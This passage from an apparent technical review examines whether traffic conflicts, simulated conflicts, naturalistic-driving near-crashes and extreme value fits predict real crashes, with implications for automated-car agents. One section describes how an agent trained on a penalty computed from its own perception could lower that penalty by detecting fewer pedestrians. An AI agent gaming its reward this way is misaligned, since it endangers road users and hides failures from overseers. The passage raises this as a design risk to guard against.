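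Low correlations are hard to interpret because crash counts themselves vary by chance. At 240 junctions in Washington State, Oppe reports, the correlation between one year's crashes and another's was only 0.62 to 0.69. Zegeer and Deen found 0.64 at 60 Kentucky junctions. A surrogate that perfectly measured the long-run crash rate would therefore still correlate imperfectly with a single year's crashes. The standard formula, which Oppe's own example follows, is:

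observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of conflict count × reliability of crash count)

The true correlation is the one between long-run conflict and crash rates. Reliability is the correlation between two repeated counts of the same thing, such as crashes in two different years. Oppe supposes a true correlation of 0.80 and reliabilities of 0.90 for conflicts and 0.50 for crashes. The observed correlation is then 0.80 × √(0.90 × 0.50) = 0.54. Conflicts still predict crashes better than past crashes do, because one year's crashes would correlate with the next year's at only 0.50. If the reliability of the conflict count falls to 0.70, the observed correlation falls to 0.47 and past crashes become the better predictor.

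In the Washington data, even a perfect surrogate would have had a correlation of only about 0.81 (the square root of 0.66) with one year's crashes. Chance therefore explains only part of the gap between 0.48 and 1.

### Estimating the expected number of crashes

In 1986, Ezra Hauer and Per Gårder concluded more generally that a site's safety should be judged by its expected number of crashes, meaning the average over many years if nothing changed. By their definition, a surrogate is valid if it estimates this number without bias and with a small enough variance, so it should be tested on that rather than on its correlation with a noisy crash count.

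Suppose a junction averages 4 crashes a year over the long run. An engineer who doesn't know this rate could estimate it by counting crashes. A one-year count has a typical error of √4 = 2 crashes, and the average over three years has a typical error of about 1.2.

The engineer could instead count conflicts for two days. Suppose observers record 80 serious conflicts, or 40 a day, and studies of similar junctions found one crash for every 3,650 such conflicts. The estimate is then 40 × 365 / 3,650 = 4 crashes a year. Chance variation in the 80 conflicts adds an error of about 11%. If the crash-to-conflict ratio also varies by 40% from junction to junction, the combined error is about 41%, or 1.7 crashes. Two days of observation would be slightly more accurate than a year of crash records, but less accurate than three years.

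Observing for eight days would reduce the counting error to about 6%, but the total error would still be about 1.6 crashes because nearly all of it comes from the ratio. The estimate could also be biased. If the ratio came from junctions with slower traffic, it might be too low for this one, and counting more conflicts would not reveal the mistake.

Hauer argued in 1975 that conflict counts are worth using where there are fewer than three or four crashes a year. Oppe agreed with critics that Hauer's calculation assumed the same crash-to-conflict ratio at every junction, and so left out the main source of error in the example.

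### The Kansas City test

Migletz, Glauz and Bauer had already tested conflicts as estimates of expected crashes, with Hauer as a consultant, in the Federal Highway Administration's *Relationships Between Traffic Conflicts and Accidents* (1985). Their observers spent four days at each of 46 junctions in the Kansas City area. The junctions had 1,292 crashes in three years, but only 319 were of a type that matched a conflict and happened on a dry road in the daytime, from Monday to Thursday. That left about seven per junction before the researchers divided them by type.

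The ratio of crashes to conflicts depended heavily on the type of conflict:

| Type of conflict | Junction | Crashes per million conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles travelling in the same direction | Signals, heavy traffic | 1.4 |
| Vehicles travelling in the same direction | Signals, medium traffic | 2.7 |
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | Signals, heavy traffic | 671 |
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | Signals, medium traffic | 185 |
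| Vehicles crossing at right angles | No signals, medium traffic | 735 |
| Vehicles crossing at right angles | No signals, light traffic | 489 |

At a busy junction with signals, one left-turn conflict carries about the same crash risk as 480 same-direction conflicts. A total that counts every conflict equally mostly measures the least dangerous kind. A proximity penalty that treats every short time-to-collision equally would have the same problem.

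The researchers then set aside eight junctions, calculated the ratios from the others, and predicted crashes at the eight for 1982. At one of the eight, observers counted 1,386 same-direction conflicts a day. Multiplying that by 1.308 crashes per million conflicts and by the 209 days a year that the study covered gives a prediction of 0.38 crashes. The junction had four crashes in 1982, which had a probability of about 1 in 1,600 based on its record for the previous three years.

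Across all eight junctions, conflicts predicted 18.20 crashes and past crashes predicted 19.64, while 20 occurred. Migletz and colleagues concluded that conflicts predicted crashes nearly as accurately as past crashes did, and just as precisely.

The total hides large errors at individual junctions. The table shows left-turn crashes at two of the busiest.

| Junction | Predicted from conflicts | Predicted from past crashes | Crashes in 1982 |
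|---|---|---|---|
| Holmes and 75th | 3.88 | 8.33 | 9 |
| Troost and 75th | 6.51 | 3.33 | 2 |

Predictions from conflicts rank these junctions in the wrong order, but the two errors nearly cancel in the total. An accurate total is fairly easy to get, since the ratios came from similar junctions in the same area. Even predicting the class average for each junction could have come close. Of the 16 individual predictions, past crashes gave the closer figure in nine and conflicts in six, with one tie, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

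The claim of equal precision also favors conflicts. For past crashes, the researchers used the spread of single years, although a three-year average varies less. For conflicts, they used the uncertainty in the average ratio across junctions, although the ratio at any one junction can be much further from that average. Past crashes had the smaller relative error in 8 of the 13 cases where the researchers could calculate it, or in 9 if we use the error of the three-year average.

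The study also reports ordinary correlations. Conflicts correlated significantly with crashes in three of eight combinations of conflict type and junction class, while traffic volume did in five. Migletz and colleagues regarded correlation as the wrong test, for the same reason as Hauer and Gårder. Traffic volume is still a useful benchmark because it costs much less to measure than conflicts do, so a conflict count has to provide information about crashes that volume doesn't.

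An engineer who has both conflict and crash records for a road can combine the two estimates, giving more weight to the one with the lower variance. At Troost and 75th, the conflict estimate of 6.51 had a variance of 20.4 and the crash estimate of 3.33 had a variance of 4.33. The combined estimate is 3.88, with a variance of 3.57. Most of the information came from the crashes, but adding the conflicts made the result slightly more precise. A developer could combine an agent's margins with its crash record in the same way, provided the crash-to-conflict ratio holds for that agent.

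Migletz and colleagues recommended that future tests count conflicts for only one or two days per junction, but include more junctions and more years of crash data. As in the worked example, a better estimate of the ratio would have helped them more than counting more conflicts.

### Conflicts in simulated traffic

If simulated conflicts predicted real crashes, engineers could compare the safety of road designs before building them. Gettman, Pu, Sayed and Shelby tested whether they do in the Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008). Their software takes vehicle paths from a traffic simulator and finds pairs of vehicles whose time to collision (TTC) falls to 1.5 s or less.

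Researchers used the simulator VISSIM to model 83 signalized junctions in British Columbia, Canada. For each junction, they simulated five one-hour periods of morning peak traffic and compared the average number of conflicts with at least three years of crash records. The Federal Highway Administration's summary of the project, *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)*, reports a rank correlation of 0.463 between conflicts and crashes. A model that predicted crashes from conflicts explained 41% of the variation between junctions.

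The simulated traffic contained too few conflicts between vehicles on crossing paths. The first three junctions in the Federal Highway Administration's table of results averaged 42 to 70 conflicts an hour, none of them crossing conflicts. This is a serious gap because left-turn and crossing conflicts carried by far the most crash risk in Kansas City.

The results also depended on the simulator. Gettman and colleagues ran a few junctions through four simulators. The table gives the number of conflicts in one simulated morning peak hour at a junction near Atlanta, Georgia, and at another in Grand Rapids, Michigan.

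| Simulator | Atlanta | Grand Rapids | Atlanta count ÷ Grand Rapids count |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISSIM | 85 | 59 | 1.4 |
| AIMSUN | 271 | 128 | 2.1 |
| PARAMICS | 427 | 46 | 9.3 |
| TEXAS | 2,178 | 138 | 15.8 |

All four simulators produced more conflicts at the Atlanta junction, but the ratio between the junctions ranged from 1.4 to 15.8, so multiplying one simulator's counts by a constant would not match another's. For the same reason, a limit on short margins that suits an agent in one simulator may be far too strict or too loose in another.

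Simulators use simplified driving rules that sometimes let two vehicles occupy the same space, which could not happen on a real road. The researchers removed these "crashes", along with encounters at very low speed, before comparing designs. In one test with light traffic, the removed events made up about two-thirds of the total.

They then compared 11 pairs of road designs, many with a known or expected difference in safety, and got mixed results. In one pair, drivers turned left either through gaps in oncoming traffic or during a separate signal phase. The separate phase has the better crash history. In the simulation it reduced crossing conflicts, but in heavy traffic it raised total conflicts from 5.7 to 22.4 per 100 vehicles, so judging by the total would have favoured the more dangerous design.

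For other pairs, the answer changed with the amount of traffic. A diamond interchange, a common layout for motorway exits, had more conflicts than a pair of roundabouts in light traffic but only a third as many in heavy traffic. In many comparisons, one design had fewer conflicts while the other had longer average times to collision or less severe encounters. Gettman and colleagues concluded that engineers need an index that combines the number of conflicts, their closeness and the likely severity of a crash. Choosing the weights for such an index requires evidence about crashes.

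### Before and after a road change

Real left-turn signals gave a more encouraging result. When engineers in Kentucky added separate left-turn phases at a number of junctions, left-turn conflicts in peak hours fell by 81% and left-turn crashes by 85%. These figures look like strong evidence that a change which reduces conflicts also reduces crashes by about the same percentage.

But the conflict figure covers three junctions and the crash figure covers 24 others in a separate study, so the comparison can't show that junctions with a larger fall in conflicts also had a larger fall in crashes. Zegeer and Deen also don't describe a comparison group of unchanged junctions.

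A comparison group would matter because of regression to the mean. Engineers tend to improve a junction after an unusually bad year, and the next year is likely to be better whatever they do. Suppose 100 junctions each average 2 left-turn crashes a year in the long run. In any one year, about 14 will have 4 or more by chance, averaging 4.5 each. If engineers add signals at those 14 and the signals have no effect, the average should still fall to 2 the next year, a drop of 56%.

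This effect could have been considerable in Kentucky. In an earlier study, inspectors found that 99 of 208 places identified as hazardous from crash records needed no improvement, and crashes at those 99 fell back to normal levels the following year. The left-turn study recommended new signals where an approach had four left-turn crashes in a year, the same threshold as in the example.

If regression to the mean alone would have halved the crashes, the signals reduced them from 50% of the original number to 15%, a fall of 70%. The signals would still have prevented many crashes, but the close match between 81% and 85% would be a coincidence. When engineers choose junctions because of their high crash counts, regression to the mean affects conflict counts less, because a year with unusually many crashes need not have unusually many conflicts.

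These figures also cover only left-turn events. A separate phase makes drivers stop more often, which could cause more rear-end crashes. Engineers would have to count every type of crash to find out whether the change made the junction safer overall.

Two other Kentucky studies looked at different changes. At high-speed junctions, engineers installed a system that keeps the light green a little longer when a vehicle is approaching. Certain conflicts around the end of the green phase fell by 62% at two junctions, and total crashes fell by 54% at three junctions with similar systems. This comparison has much the same weaknesses as the left-turn comparison and covers even fewer junctions.

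The other study tested raised road markers at five places where a motorway lane ends. Sudden, unexpected manoeuvres fell by 27%, but the rate of braking did not change significantly. Someone who measured only braking would have concluded that the markers had no effect. Without crash counts, there is no way to tell which measure better indicated safety.

### Hard braking as a surrogate

Phones and connected cars can now record hard braking on far more roads than observers could visit. This is close to Perkins and Harris's original idea, but uses a deceleration threshold instead of brake lights. The threshold should exclude much of the gentle braking in queues that dominated the Kentucky counts.

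Hard braking could also cover crashes that conflict counts have missed. In the Kansas City study, braking sharply behind a car stopping at a red light did not count as a conflict, yet about 10% of all crashes at junctions with signals happened in this situation. Migletz and colleagues suggested severe braking in such cases as a separate surrogate.

However, braking records also miss some hazards, because a driver who never sees a hazard does not brake for it. Oppe asked in 1977 whether some conflicts become crashes because the driver does not react. If so, roads where drivers often overlook a hazard could have few hard-braking events and many crashes. The same applies to an automated car. Hard braking shows that the car detected a hazard, possibly late, but a car that fails to detect a pedestrian can hit one without any earlier hard braking on its record.

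## Comparing near-crashes with crashes recorded inside cars

Oppe suspected that some conflicts become crashes because the driver never reacts. Testing this requires a record of the seconds before a crash, which naturalistic driving studies provide. Researchers fit volunteers' cars with cameras and sensors, then record everyday driving for months or years with little intervention. The same cars record both crashes and near-crashes, so researchers can compare how each began and how the driver responded.

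### How the 100-Car study found its events

The 100-Car study followed 100 cars around Washington, DC, for 12 to 13 months. Cameras filmed the driver's face and hands as well as the road, and radar measured the distance to vehicles ahead and behind. The cameras produced more than six terabytes of video, too much to watch in full, so software searched the sensor data for triggers, such as braking at 0.6 g (about 6 m/s²) or more, or a sideways acceleration of at least 0.7 g. Gentler braking, of at least 0.4 g, counted if the time to collision (TTC) with the vehicle ahead was 4 s or less. Drivers could also press a button to flag an event.

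Reviewers watched 90 seconds of video around each of more than 110,000 triggers. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) analysed the 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes they identified, leaving out 8,295 milder incidents. Any measurable contact counted as a crash. Only 12 of the 69 crashes appeared in police reports, and 36 were light contacts or tyre strikes, so the study mostly compares near-crashes with minor crashes.

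### Risk estimates with and without near-crashes

Drivers with more near-crashes also had more crashes. In a model that Guo and colleagues fitted to 234 drivers, each additional near-crash was associated with 23% more crashes, so a driver with five near-crashes would have about 2.8 times as many crashes as a driver with none. The model does not account for how much each person drove, so some of the association may reflect driving time. The 234 drivers include friends and relatives who used the cars only occasionally and had less opportunity for either kind of event.

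Guo and colleagues also tested whether adding near-crashes to crashes improves estimates of what makes driving dangerous. They used odds ratios, which compare how common a factor is in crashes and in ordinary driving. Drivers were drowsy in 14 crashes and alert in 55. In a random sample of ordinary driving, they were drowsy in 599 six-second clips and alert in 16,745. The odds ratio is (14/55) / (599/16,745) = 7.1. A ratio of 1 would mean no association between drowsiness and crashes. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last two columns are calculated from the study's counts.

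| Factor | Odds ratio, crashes only | Odds ratio, with near-crashes added | Near-crashes per crash, factor present | Near-crashes per crash, factor absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness | 7.12 (3.94–12.87) | 4.32 (3.48–5.36) | 6.9 | 12.1 |
| Complex distraction, such as dialling | 5.58 (2.23–13.98) | 4.29 (3.11–5.91) | 8.4 | 11.2 |
| Wet, icy or snowy road | 3.11 (1.81–5.33) | 1.56 (1.28–1.90) | 5.9 | 12.8 |
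| Bad weather | 1.79 (0.89–3.63) | 1.12 (0.87–1.44) | 6.9 | 11.6 |
| Darkness, dawn or dusk | 1.40 (0.86–2.28) | 1.21 (1.04–1.40) | 10.0 | 11.7 |

Adding near-crashes narrowed every interval but also lowered every estimate. The last two columns explain the drop. If k₁ is the number of near-crashes per crash when the factor is present, and k₀ the number when it is absent, then:

combined odds ratio = crash-only odds ratio × (1 + k₁) / (1 + k₀)

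For drowsiness this gives 7.12 × 7.9/13.1 = 4.3. The two odds ratios agree only if the factor leaves the ratio of near-crashes to crashes unchanged. All five factors lowered that ratio, so a larger share of events involving them ended in a crash.

A strong correlation between the two counts does not rule this out. Across four types of road surface, the counts of crashes and near-crashes fit a straight line almost perfectly (R² = 0.99), mainly because most driving happens on dry roads. But dry roads had 13 near-crashes per crash and snow had only one, although the snow figure comes from just eight events.

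### Missing and late reactions

The clearest difference between the two groups was whether the driver of the instrumented car reacted.

| Type of conflict | Driver reacted, crashes | Driver reacted, near-crashes |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 45 of 68 (66%) | 723 of 760 (95%) |
| With a vehicle ahead | 5 of 14 (36%) | 377 of 377 (100%) |
| With a vehicle behind | 5 of 12 (42%) | 49 of 70 (70%) |
| Single vehicle | 20 of 22 (91%) | 47 of 48 (98%) |

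Part of this difference follows from the definition of a near-crash, which requires somebody to make a rapid evasive manoeuvre, so near-crashes are largely cases in which someone successfully avoided a crash. If the driver did nothing, another road user must have acted. A driver behind often does so, but a driver ahead can do little to avoid being hit.

The triggers also tend to miss events in which no driver reacts to the hazard. Suppose a driver looks down at a phone while closing on a slower car, and the other car turns off just in time. Neither driver brakes or swerves, and the distracted driver has no reason to press the button. A short TTC to the vehicle ahead counted as a trigger only if the car also braked or accelerated at 0.4 g or more. The study would therefore usually miss a driver's failure to notice a hazard unless it led to a crash.

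Fourteen crashes are too few to show how often drivers fail to react. The second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2) ran a larger study, with more than 3,400 drivers across the United States. The National Academies' *Analysis of Naturalistic Driving Study Data* (2014) compares 46 rear-end crashes from this study with 211 near-crashes. Drivers did not react in 17% of these crashes, far below the 64% in the 100-Car study's conflicts with a vehicle ahead. Researchers detected almost all the near-crashes by hard braking, but identified the crashes mainly through reports from study sites and an automatic crash detector. The two groups therefore differ partly because researchers found them in different ways.

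In SHRP 2, drivers more often reacted late than not at all. *Evaluating Relationships Between Perception-Reaction Times, Emergency Deceleration Rates, and Crash Outcomes* (Wood and Zhang, 2017) matched crashes with similar near-crashes and found that drivers who crashed reacted 0.487 s later on average. They also braked 0.018 g less hard. At 20 m/s, the delay adds almost 10 m to the stopping distance, while the weaker braking adds only about 1.5 m if the driver would otherwise have braked at 5 m/s².

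Eye movements help to explain the delay. According to the National Academies analysis, drivers who crashed typically looked away just before the gap to the vehicle ahead began to close, and looked back too late to avoid it. Most of these glances lasted less than 2 s. Drivers in near-crashes showed a similar but weaker pattern, and their glances away from the road were not significantly different in length. This suggests that many rear-end crashes and near-crashes begin in the same way, and that the outcome depends on small differences in timing.

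### Objections to the severity pyramid

*Estimating Crash Risk Using Naturalistic Driving Study Data* (Guo, 2010) arranges the 100-Car events as a severity pyramid, with 69 crashes above 761 near-crashes and 8,295 incidents. According to the accompanying text, reducing less severe events can reduce severe ones. The study could not test this claim about validity under intervention because it did not try to change how anyone drove.

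The proportions in the pyramid also depend on how researchers define and find events. The 100-Car study had 11 near-crashes per crash. SHRP 2 initially had fewer than two, with 2,705 near-crashes and 1,549 crashes, according to *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database*. SHRP 2 counted unplanned departures from the road as crashes, even if only one tyre left the paved surface. The ratios could differ this much even if people drove equally safely in both studies.

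Knipling's *Naturalistic Driving Events* (2015) challenged the pyramid more fundamentally. Crashes belong in it because researchers can rank their consequences, such as damage, injury and death. Near-crashes have no such consequences, and researchers select them by manoeuvres such as hard braking. This method does not ensure that the events it collects have causes similar to those of serious crashes.

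Even fatal and minor crashes can differ greatly in type. Among US truck crashes in 2012, a passenger vehicle crossed the centre of the road and hit the truck head-on in 17.7% of fatal crashes, but in 0.2% of those that caused only damage. Pedestrians or cyclists were involved in 9.1% of the fatal crashes and fewer than 0.1% of the damage-only ones. Reducing minor crashes could therefore leave many causes of fatal crashes unaddressed.

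Knipling found similar differences within the 100-Car study. The precipitating factor is the action that starts an event, such as the vehicle ahead braking. Across 54 such factors, the numbers of crashes and near-crashes had a correlation of only 0.18. The correlation rises to about 0.41 without one factor, a decelerating vehicle ahead, which started 175 near-crashes but no crashes. The proportion of crashes still varied widely among the other factors. Drifting over the right edge of the road started 14 crashes and 21 near-crashes, while lane changes by other vehicles started one crash and 129 near-crashes.

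For trucks, Knipling compared 915 events from instrumented vehicles with a nationally representative study of crashes that killed or injured someone.

| Characteristic | Instrumented-truck events | Serious truck crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver made no avoidance manoeuvre | 1.5% | 43.8% |
| Truck hit, or would have hit, the vehicle ahead | 43.1% | 12.3% |
| Oncoming vehicle entered the truck's path | 0.4% | 5.6% |
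| Truck driver mainly at fault | 80.9% | 55.3% |

The first row shows that a collection of avoidance manoeuvres represents serious crashes poorly. It does not mean that 43.8% of truck drivers failed to notice a hazard, because some had no time or room to act, for instance when another vehicle hit them from behind.

Drowsiness is the most striking example. In one study of 3,270 truck events, the risk of an event was 1.9 times as high when observers rated the driver as less fatigued. In another, event rates were lowest before dawn, when crashes caused by drivers falling asleep are most common. Someone who measured safety by these events could conclude that tired drivers are safer. In the 100-Car data, by contrast, drowsy drivers had more near-crashes, with an odds ratio of about 4.1, but the increase was smaller than for crashes. The truck studies used broader mixtures of events, which may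 explain part of the difference.

Knipling accepts that near-crashes can help identify drivers with a high crash rate, but notes that a single trait, such as a tendency to speed, could explain this without the events sharing other causes. *Behavior Based Predictive Safety Analytics Pilot Study* found that drivers' scores for sensation seeking and traffic violations correlated at about 0.2 with near-crashes, but at 0.02 to 0.1 with crashes. Crashes are rarer, so chance would weaken their correlations with these scores even if the traits affected both kinds of event equally.

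### Whether the last response is a risk factor

Guo and colleagues had anticipated the objection about missing reactions. They define a causal mechanism as the conditions that start a dangerous event, such as distraction or an icy road, excluding the driver's last response. The same mechanism can then lead to a near-crash if the driver brakes in time and to a crash otherwise. They add that near-crashes consistently bias risk estimates downward, so an estimate that combines them with crashes can serve as a lower bound on the true risk.

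The first part of this reply works only if a driver's last response is independent of the risk factors. There were 6.9 near-crashes per crash for drowsy drivers and 12.1 for alert ones. These ratios would be the same if drowsiness caused more dangerous events but did not affect how drivers responded to them. Other differences between the events may contribute, but a drowsy driver is also likely to react late. Knipling points out that a standard classification of driver errors includes three categories defined by absent or faulty reactions, and that these accounted for about two-thirds of known driver errors in two national crash studies.

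The claim about bias fails for traffic density, a factor outside the five in the table. In free-flowing traffic, the 100-Car study recorded 41 crashes and 244 near-crashes. In denser but stable traffic, it recorded 7 crashes and 191 near-crashes. Adding near-crashes to the comparison makes denser traffic look about four times as dangerous, relative to free-flowing traffic, as crashes alone do:

(198/285) / (7/41) = 4.1

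The numerator compares all events and the denominator compares crashes, so the amount of ordinary driving in each kind of traffic cancels out. Guo and colleagues suggest that drivers may be more alert in dense traffic, so more conflicts would end as near-crashes rather than crashes. In that case, the combined estimate would be an upper bound instead of a lower one.

SHRP 2 provides another exception. In its rear-end events, talking or listening on a phone had an odds ratio of 0.1 for crashes and near-crashes combined, which suggests a protective effect. None of the 46 crashes involved a phone conversation, so the estimate from crashes alone would be zero, and including near-crashes raised it to 0.1. The absence of conversations in the crashes could be due to chance. About 5% of the matched clips of ordinary driving included a conversation, and at that rate there would be about a 9% chance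 of finding none in 46 crashes.

Even when the bias is downward, it can hide a serious risk. *Near crash characteristics among risky drivers using the SHRP2 naturalistic driving study* (Seacrist, Douglas and colleagues, 2020) counted events in which the driver was at fault.

| Age | Crashes per million miles | Near-crashes per million miles | Both per million miles | Near-crashes per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
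| 16–19 | 23.5 | 185.2 | 208.8 | 7.9 |
| 20–24 | 17.9 | 156.8 | 174.7 | 8.8 |
| 35–54 | 3.9 | 103.2 | 107.1 | 24.5 |
| 70 and over | 23.1 | 73.0 | 96.1 | 3.2 |

Drivers aged 70 and over crashed about six times as often as those aged 35 to 54, but had 29% fewer near-crashes. Counting crashes and near-crashes together makes the older drivers look 10% safer. That combined ratio of 0.9 is technically a correct lower bound on the true ratio of about 6, but it would not alert anyone to the danger. Near-crashes do reveal that teenagers are at higher risk than middle-aged drivers, but they make the risk look about twice as high instead of six times.

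A more flexible approach estimates the crash-to-near-crash ratio separately for different conditions. *Crashes and crash-surrogate events* (2012) modelled the ratio from the circumstances of each event and reported reasonable agreement with observed crashes, but used only 13 crashes and 38 near-crashes. The method also needs crash data for each important condition.

### Severe and mild near-crashes

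A narrower selection of near-crashes might match crashes better, because some of the 761 events came much closer to a crash than others. *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity* (McClafferty and Walker, 2024) presents a four-level severity scale. Trained reviewers combine TTC, relative speed and the type of conflict with their own judgement, and raise the rating when a vulnerable road user is involved. The force of the evasive manoeuvre is a poor guide to severity by itself, because drivers often brake harder than they need to. McClafferty and Walker say that severe near-crashes may be the most similar to crashes, but they did not test this. Their study tested whether reviewers agreed on the ratings.

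Researchers at Virginia Tech have since rated the severity of 2,000 SHRP 2 near-crashes and compared them with crashes and ordinary driving. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence, 2026) supports using near-crashes to model high- and moderate-severity events, but calls for better surrogates for extreme crashes. This fits the idea that severe near-crashes resemble crashes more than mild near-crashes do, at least below the most extreme level.

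Selecting severe near-crashes should reduce the difference in timing, because they include drivers who reacted only just in time, but the sample will still lack drivers who never reacted. Selection can also introduce errors, and *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* found a severe discrepancy between rear-striking near-crashes and crashes in the 100-Car data.

### Hazards that an agent never perceives

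An automated car's own near-miss log omits hazards that the car fails to detect, as does its hard-braking record. The number of logged near-misses can therefore fall while the car becomes more dangerous.

Suppose 1,000 pedestrians step in front of a fleet of automated cars. The cars detect 990 of them and brake hard each time, which adds 990 near-misses to the log. They fail to detect the other ten. Nine of those jump clear and one is hit. A software update then makes detection slightly worse, so the cars fail to detect 20 pedestrians in every 1,000. Every 1,000 pedestrians now add 980 near-misses to the log, which looks like a 1% improvement, but the expected number hit has doubled to two.

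Training on such a log could make the agent's perception worse. If the proximity penalty uses the agent's own estimate of where people are, an agent that fails to detect a pedestrian gets no penalty until it hits them. An agent that can influence its own perception could then lower its penalty by detecting fewer hazards. In a simulator, the designer can prevent this by calculating the penalty from everyone's true position while giving the agent only simulated sensor readings.

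Real roads have no such record of true positions, so the designer needs evidence that does not depend on the agent detecting the hazard. Other road users' reactions are one source. The 100-Car data include 21 near-crashes with a vehicle behind in which the instrumented car's driver did not react. An automated car could flag moments when somebody nearby brakes hard or jumps aside, even if its software detected no danger, but its sensors would still have to pick up that person's movement. Roadside cameras, or a separate perception system that reanalyses the raw recordings later, could catch some of the hazards the car missed.

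Reviewers can also check random clips of apparently uneventful driving, but finding rare failures this way takes a lot of video. The 17,344 clips of ordinary driving in Guo and colleagues' analysis total about 29 hours. If a car failed to detect a pedestrian in its path once every 1,000 hours, a sample of that size would have about a 3% chance of including at least one failure.

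## Estimating crash probability from the closest encounters

Converting conflicts or near-crashes into expected crashes requires a ratio, and estimating that ratio requires crash records. Extreme value statistics avoids the need for these records. Engineers use it to estimate once-in-a-century sea levels from a few decades of yearly maximums. Researchers can apply it to a junction by recording the smallest post-encroachment time (PET) in each hour, fitting a curve to these minima, and using the curve to estimate the chance that the PET reaches zero, which would be a crash.

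The fit uses no crash data and doesn't require every junction to have the same crash-to-conflict ratio. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) lists both as advantages over counting conflicts. It also states the main assumption, that behaviour varies smoothly enough for the curve to hold beyond the observed encounters.

### Fitting a curve to the smallest margins

The mathematics deals with maxima, so researchers put a minus sign in front of each PET. A gap of 2 s becomes −2, closer encounters have higher values, and a crash is any value of zero or more. If each hour contains many encounters of a similar kind, the hourly maxima approximately follow the generalised extreme value distribution, whatever the distribution of single encounters:

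G(z) = exp{ −[1 + ξ·(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) }

G(z) is the probability that the highest value in an hour is no more than z. The location μ is roughly where the hourly maxima centre, the scale σ is how widely they spread, and the shape ξ determines how quickly very high values become less likely. When ξ is negative, values above μ − σ/ξ have zero probability. The probability of a crash in an hour is 1 − G(0).

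For example, with a location of −2 s, a scale of 0.4 s and a shape of −0.10, the term in square brackets at z = 0 is 1 − 0.10 × 2/0.4 = 0.5. Raising it to the power of 10 gives about 0.001, or one crash in 1,000 hours. Only the shape varies in the table, and the last column assumes 12 hours of similar traffic every day.

| Shape | Smallest PET in a typical hour | Smallest PET in the worst hour of 10 | Smallest PET in the worst hour of 100 | Chance of a crash per hour | Crashes per year |
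|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 1.86 s | 1.19 s | 0.53 s | 1 in 1,000 | 4.3 |
| −0.15 | 1.86 s | 1.24 s | 0.67 s | 1 in 10,000 | 0.4 |
| −0.20 | 1.86 s | 1.28 s | 0.80 s | 0 | 0 |

An observer with a few dozen hours of video could hardly tell these junctions apart, yet one has four crashes a year and another has none. At −0.20 the curve ends exactly at zero, so crashes are impossible under the formula.

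A safety threshold taken from such a fit is just as sensitive to the shape. Suppose a designer wants no more than one crash in a million hours and the scale stays at 0.4 s. The location must then be at least 3.0 s from zero at a shape of −0.10, 2.3 s at −0.15 and 1.9 s at −0.20. Because the data barely determine the shape, the cautious course is to calculate the threshold for every shape the data allow and use the largest.

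### Predicted and recorded crashes at twelve junctions

Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006), in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, compared such predictions with crash records. They filmed Indiana junctions with traffic signals for eight hours each and measured the PET between vehicles on crossing paths. Their longer project report, *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, gives the details. They used the smallest PETs in each 15-minute interval and let the location parameter vary with the number of short PETs or the amount of traffic. They dropped four of the 16 junctions because short PETs were too rare there to fit a curve reliably.

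At seven of the remaining 12 junctions, the predicted number of daytime right-angle crashes fell within the 95% interval around the number recorded in four years. The seven appear to include two junctions with one recorded crash each and a prediction of zero, although the interval for one crash starts slightly above zero. The intervals are also so wide that, for a junction with no recorded crashes, any prediction up to 3.7 falls within the interval.

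The predictions themselves were far less certain than the crash records, as these five junctions show.

| Junction | Recorded crashes | Predicted crashes | 95% interval of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6.5 | 0 to 169 |
| B | 7 | 9.6 | 0 to 657 |
| C | 18 | 35.6 | 0 to 850 |
| D | 7 | 387 | 4 to 1,981 |
| E | 7 | 0 | 0 to 0 |

The standard errors of the fitted shapes ranged from about 0.06 to 0.23, and even the smallest was too large to distinguish neighbouring rows of the earlier table.

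Junction E is the most worrying case because the method gave a confident estimate that was wrong. It rained there during the afternoon rush hour, and Songchitruksa and Tarko suggest that drivers compensated by leaving longer gaps. The method then treated eight hours that included this wet rush hour as representative of four years. At junction D, queues often backed up across the junction, and vehicles moved slowly past each other with very short PETs. A one-second PET in a slow queue is much less dangerous than one caused by a driver running a red light, but the fit treats them alike.

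Without junction D, the correlation between predictions and records was 0.93. Also leaving out junction C, which had by far the most crashes, lowers it to about 0.64.

Longer observation would narrow the intervals. In a simulation, Songchitruksa and Tarko found that three to six weeks of observation would give estimates about as precise as four years of crash records. They generated the simulated PETs so that the end of the curve matched the recorded crashes, so they tested only the precision of the estimates and assumed that the curve gives the right crash rate.

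Later researchers have mostly worked on precision too. One option is to use every encounter beyond a set threshold instead of the closest one in each block. This wastes less data, but close encounters tend to come in clusters and the choice of threshold is partly subjective. *Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches* compares the two methods on 4,189 motorway lane changes. Another option is to combine two measures of closeness. Zheng and Sayed (2020), in *A Bivariate Bayesian Hierarchical Extreme Value Model for Traffic Conflict-based Crash Estimation*, found that this gave smaller standard errors and slightly more accurate crash estimates than using one measure. *Validating the bivariate extreme value modeling approach for road safety estimation* checks a two-measure model against crash records at four junctions with traffic signals.

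The method is now common in road-safety research. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) applies it to the time to collision (TTC) of simulated vehicles, citing earlier evidence that the method predicts crash frequency more accurately than regression does.

### Whether the curve leads to the crashes

The 100-Car study provides a more direct test because it recorded both near-crashes and crashes. Jonasson, Rootzén and Zholud, in *Selection bias in naturalistic driving studies*, describe the analysis for cars that hit, or nearly hit, the vehicle ahead. Of 384 such near-crashes, 29 had radar signals good enough to give a minimum TTC. The fitted curve had a location of −1.21 s, a scale of 0.21 s and a shape of −0.096, which gives a crash probability of about 1 in 4,400 per event. The expected number of crashes over all the near-crashes and crashes was between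 0.07 and 0.09, but there were 14.

That interval looks too narrow for a curve fitted to 29 events. But raising the shape to zero while keeping the other two values unchanged would increase the expected number to only just over one.

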